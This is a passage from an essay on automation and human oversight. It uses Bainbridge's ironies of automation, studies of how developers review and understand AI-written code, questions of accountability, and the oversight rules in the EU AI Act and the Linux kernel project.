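The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers of factories and aircraft automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and they generally have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. People are also bad at watching for long when little happens. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

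In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilots were pulling the aircraft into a stall. They never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

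There is some evidence that AI has a similar effect on skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

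Bainbridge also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A payroll program can hide a problem more simply, by continuing to print believable payslips. Suppose the firm hires its first night staff, and the program calculates hours by subtracting the start time from the finish time. On the night the clocks go back, a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. lasts nine hours, but the program pays for eight. Someone who understood the calculation could have predicted this. Knowing only that all the test cases were day shifts would not have been enough to predict it, but would still have been a good reason to check the first night payslips.

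### How closely developers check AI's code

Programmers who supervise AI coding agents increasingly have the job Bainbridge described. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. In their reviews, 53% said they concentrate on understanding the approach behind a change, and 38% said they rely on automated tests. Half sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

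Agents also run commands and read files, and these actions may do harm that doesn't show in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems did this more often than the others for six of the seven types. The sample was not representative, and a quick approval may be reasonable when the action is familiar, but less careful review is especially concerning in safety-critical work.

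Reviewers say they are stricter with code written by AI than with code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from human and AI authors.

| What reviewers say | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
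| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often satisfies them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They partly rewrite difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Reviewers also run or inspect tests more often for AI-written code, but fewer of them consider tests sufficient. Some explained that AI-written tests can be shallow or miss the risky behaviour. Most of these reviewers therefore want to understand AI-written code before they approve it.

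People may not have time to review what AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

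The company did not have to undo changes more often, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, which are the problems Naur would expect.

Other projects have moved in the opposite direction. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review in public GitHub projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, much the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the AI-written ones, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had started the agent. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code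 if that developer's check counts as independent, and less if it doesn't.

### What developers know about code that AI wrote for them

Reviewing code doesn't guarantee understanding it, and few researchers have measured how well people understand code they produced themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that none of the 95 code comprehension experiments in an earlier survey had done so. It is therefore hard to say how much AI has changed people's understanding of the code they produce.

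In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Those with the agent understood their own code less well. But when the students had to extend their programs without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. The researchers think this is because the agent's code was better to begin with, which made up for the students' weaker grasp of it. Students also understood the agent's code better when it was simpler.

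In "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior developers do tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use AI finished only slightly sooner and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging.

How well code works doesn't always show how well its developer understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers worked on a task with an AI assistant and then explained their solutions. One passed 112 of 136 tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed only 31 and explained it well. For the other eight, test results were in line with understanding. A firm that needed a new feature quickly might prefer the first developer, but the second might be more useful if the program failed and the AI couldn't fix it. Developers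 interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) said that knowing code deeply lets them fix failures in live systems faster.

### Can AI do the repairs?

If an AI model can repair and change a program, perhaps no person needs to have what Naur called the theory of the program. Naur would have disagreed, because he thought the theory depends on recognising similarities between situations, which can't be reduced to rules any more than recognising a face can. That is a good argument against relying on documents, but it doesn't show that only people can have the theory, since a neural network can learn to recognise faces from examples.

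By the end of He and colleagues' study, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests, and it was evidently able to keep changing the product. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in parts of the code created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older parts, and that smaller increase could have been due to chance. Naur's account would explain the difference if the knowledge needed to change the old code was mostly in people's heads. But the newer code also used more modern technology, which may be the real reason.

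There are signs of decay too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Late in the work on Carlini's AI-written compiler, new features frequently broke old ones. Xu (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that code needed more rework after projects adopted an AI assistant. The most experienced developers, who are the most likely to have the theory, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own.

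A firm could also have AI rewrite the whole program whenever the rules change. This is close to Naur's advice to discard a dead program and let a new team solve the problem afresh. He expected the new team to build a theory as it worked, whereas a firm that orders a new program from an AI model learns very little. But the firm may not need a theory of the code if it has a good specification and can compare the versions. It could run the old and new programs on 1,200 past payslips and check that every difference follows from the Sunday rule. An unexplained difference might be a mistake, or it might reveal an unwritten rule that the old program followed.

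Bainbridge's problem is harder to solve this way. If AI fixes the ordinary failures, people are left with the ones it can't fix, and they have even less practice than before. A payroll firm can cope by paying everyone last month's wages and correcting them later. Developers seem to value this kind of fallback. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 19% of the answers mentioned being able to limit or undo damage. An airliner's crew can't return to an earlier state in mid-flight, so somebody on board has to understand enough to fly the plane.

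### Who answers for the result

Even if a program were reliable and never needed repair, someone might object that nobody can answer for it. If a program affects people's lives, someone should be able to give them reasons for what it does. Aleti and colleagues similarly say that accountability requires clearly assigned responsibility and decisions that people can justify to different audiences.

Legal liability is the easier part, because the firm owes its staff their wages whoever or whatever wrote the program. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some learning machines to be fairly blamed for what they do. But somebody usually chose to rely on the machine, and people who know the evidence can judge whether it justified that choice without knowing how the machine works.

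If the employee who worked four ten-hour days received £800 instead of £880, she may want to know which overtime rule applied to her and whether the program followed it. Telling her that the program is right 99.9% of the time doesn't answer that. A clerk can tell her that the firm counts overtime by the week, and can check the sum by hand. To do this, the clerk needs to understand the specification, but still not the code.

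That answer isn't available when the specification doesn't determine the result. Suppose the firm uses an AI model to choose whom to interview and instructs it only to pick people who will do the job well. If the firm had excellent evidence that the model usually chooses good employees, it could justify using the model, but it couldn't tell a rejected applicant why it had rejected her. The reason lies in how the model weighed her application, so it is much more plausible to demand that someone understand the mechanism.

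In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers feared being held responsible for AI-generated code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT regarded 44.6% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 80.8% for those who could use only Google. Rahman and colleagues found that 57.5% of reviewers consider the expertise of whoever instructed the AI when deciding how far to trust its work, while 32.3% consider the tool's reputation.

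### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those firms use to choose job applicants. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on automated output, interpret that output, and override or stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a later law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

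Article 14 doesn't require overseers to know how a system's parts produce its behaviour. A recruiter could meet the requirement by knowing which applicants the system assesses inaccurately and when to ignore its output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by decisions made using some high-risk systems the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation may be harder to provide without some knowledge of how the system works internally. The Act covers systems that are themselves AI, so it probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary payroll program just because an AI model wrote it.

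The Linux kernel project has a stricter rule for code. Its policy on coding assistants requires whoever submits AI-written code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. Only a human can add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. In its guidelines on tool-generated content, the project also expects contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Developers who approve code they don't fully understand, as half of Wu and colleagues' respondents sometimes do, would not meet this standard.

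The Linux rule is easier to justify by the need for repair than by the need for trust. Other people may have to modify a contribution for decades, often after its author has left, and they need somebody who can explain it while they learn. A thoroughly tested contribution that nobody understood might work perfectly at first and still be a burden to them. However, the rule is hard to enforce, because a contributor can pass a maintainer's difficult question to the AI model that wrote the code and send back its answer.
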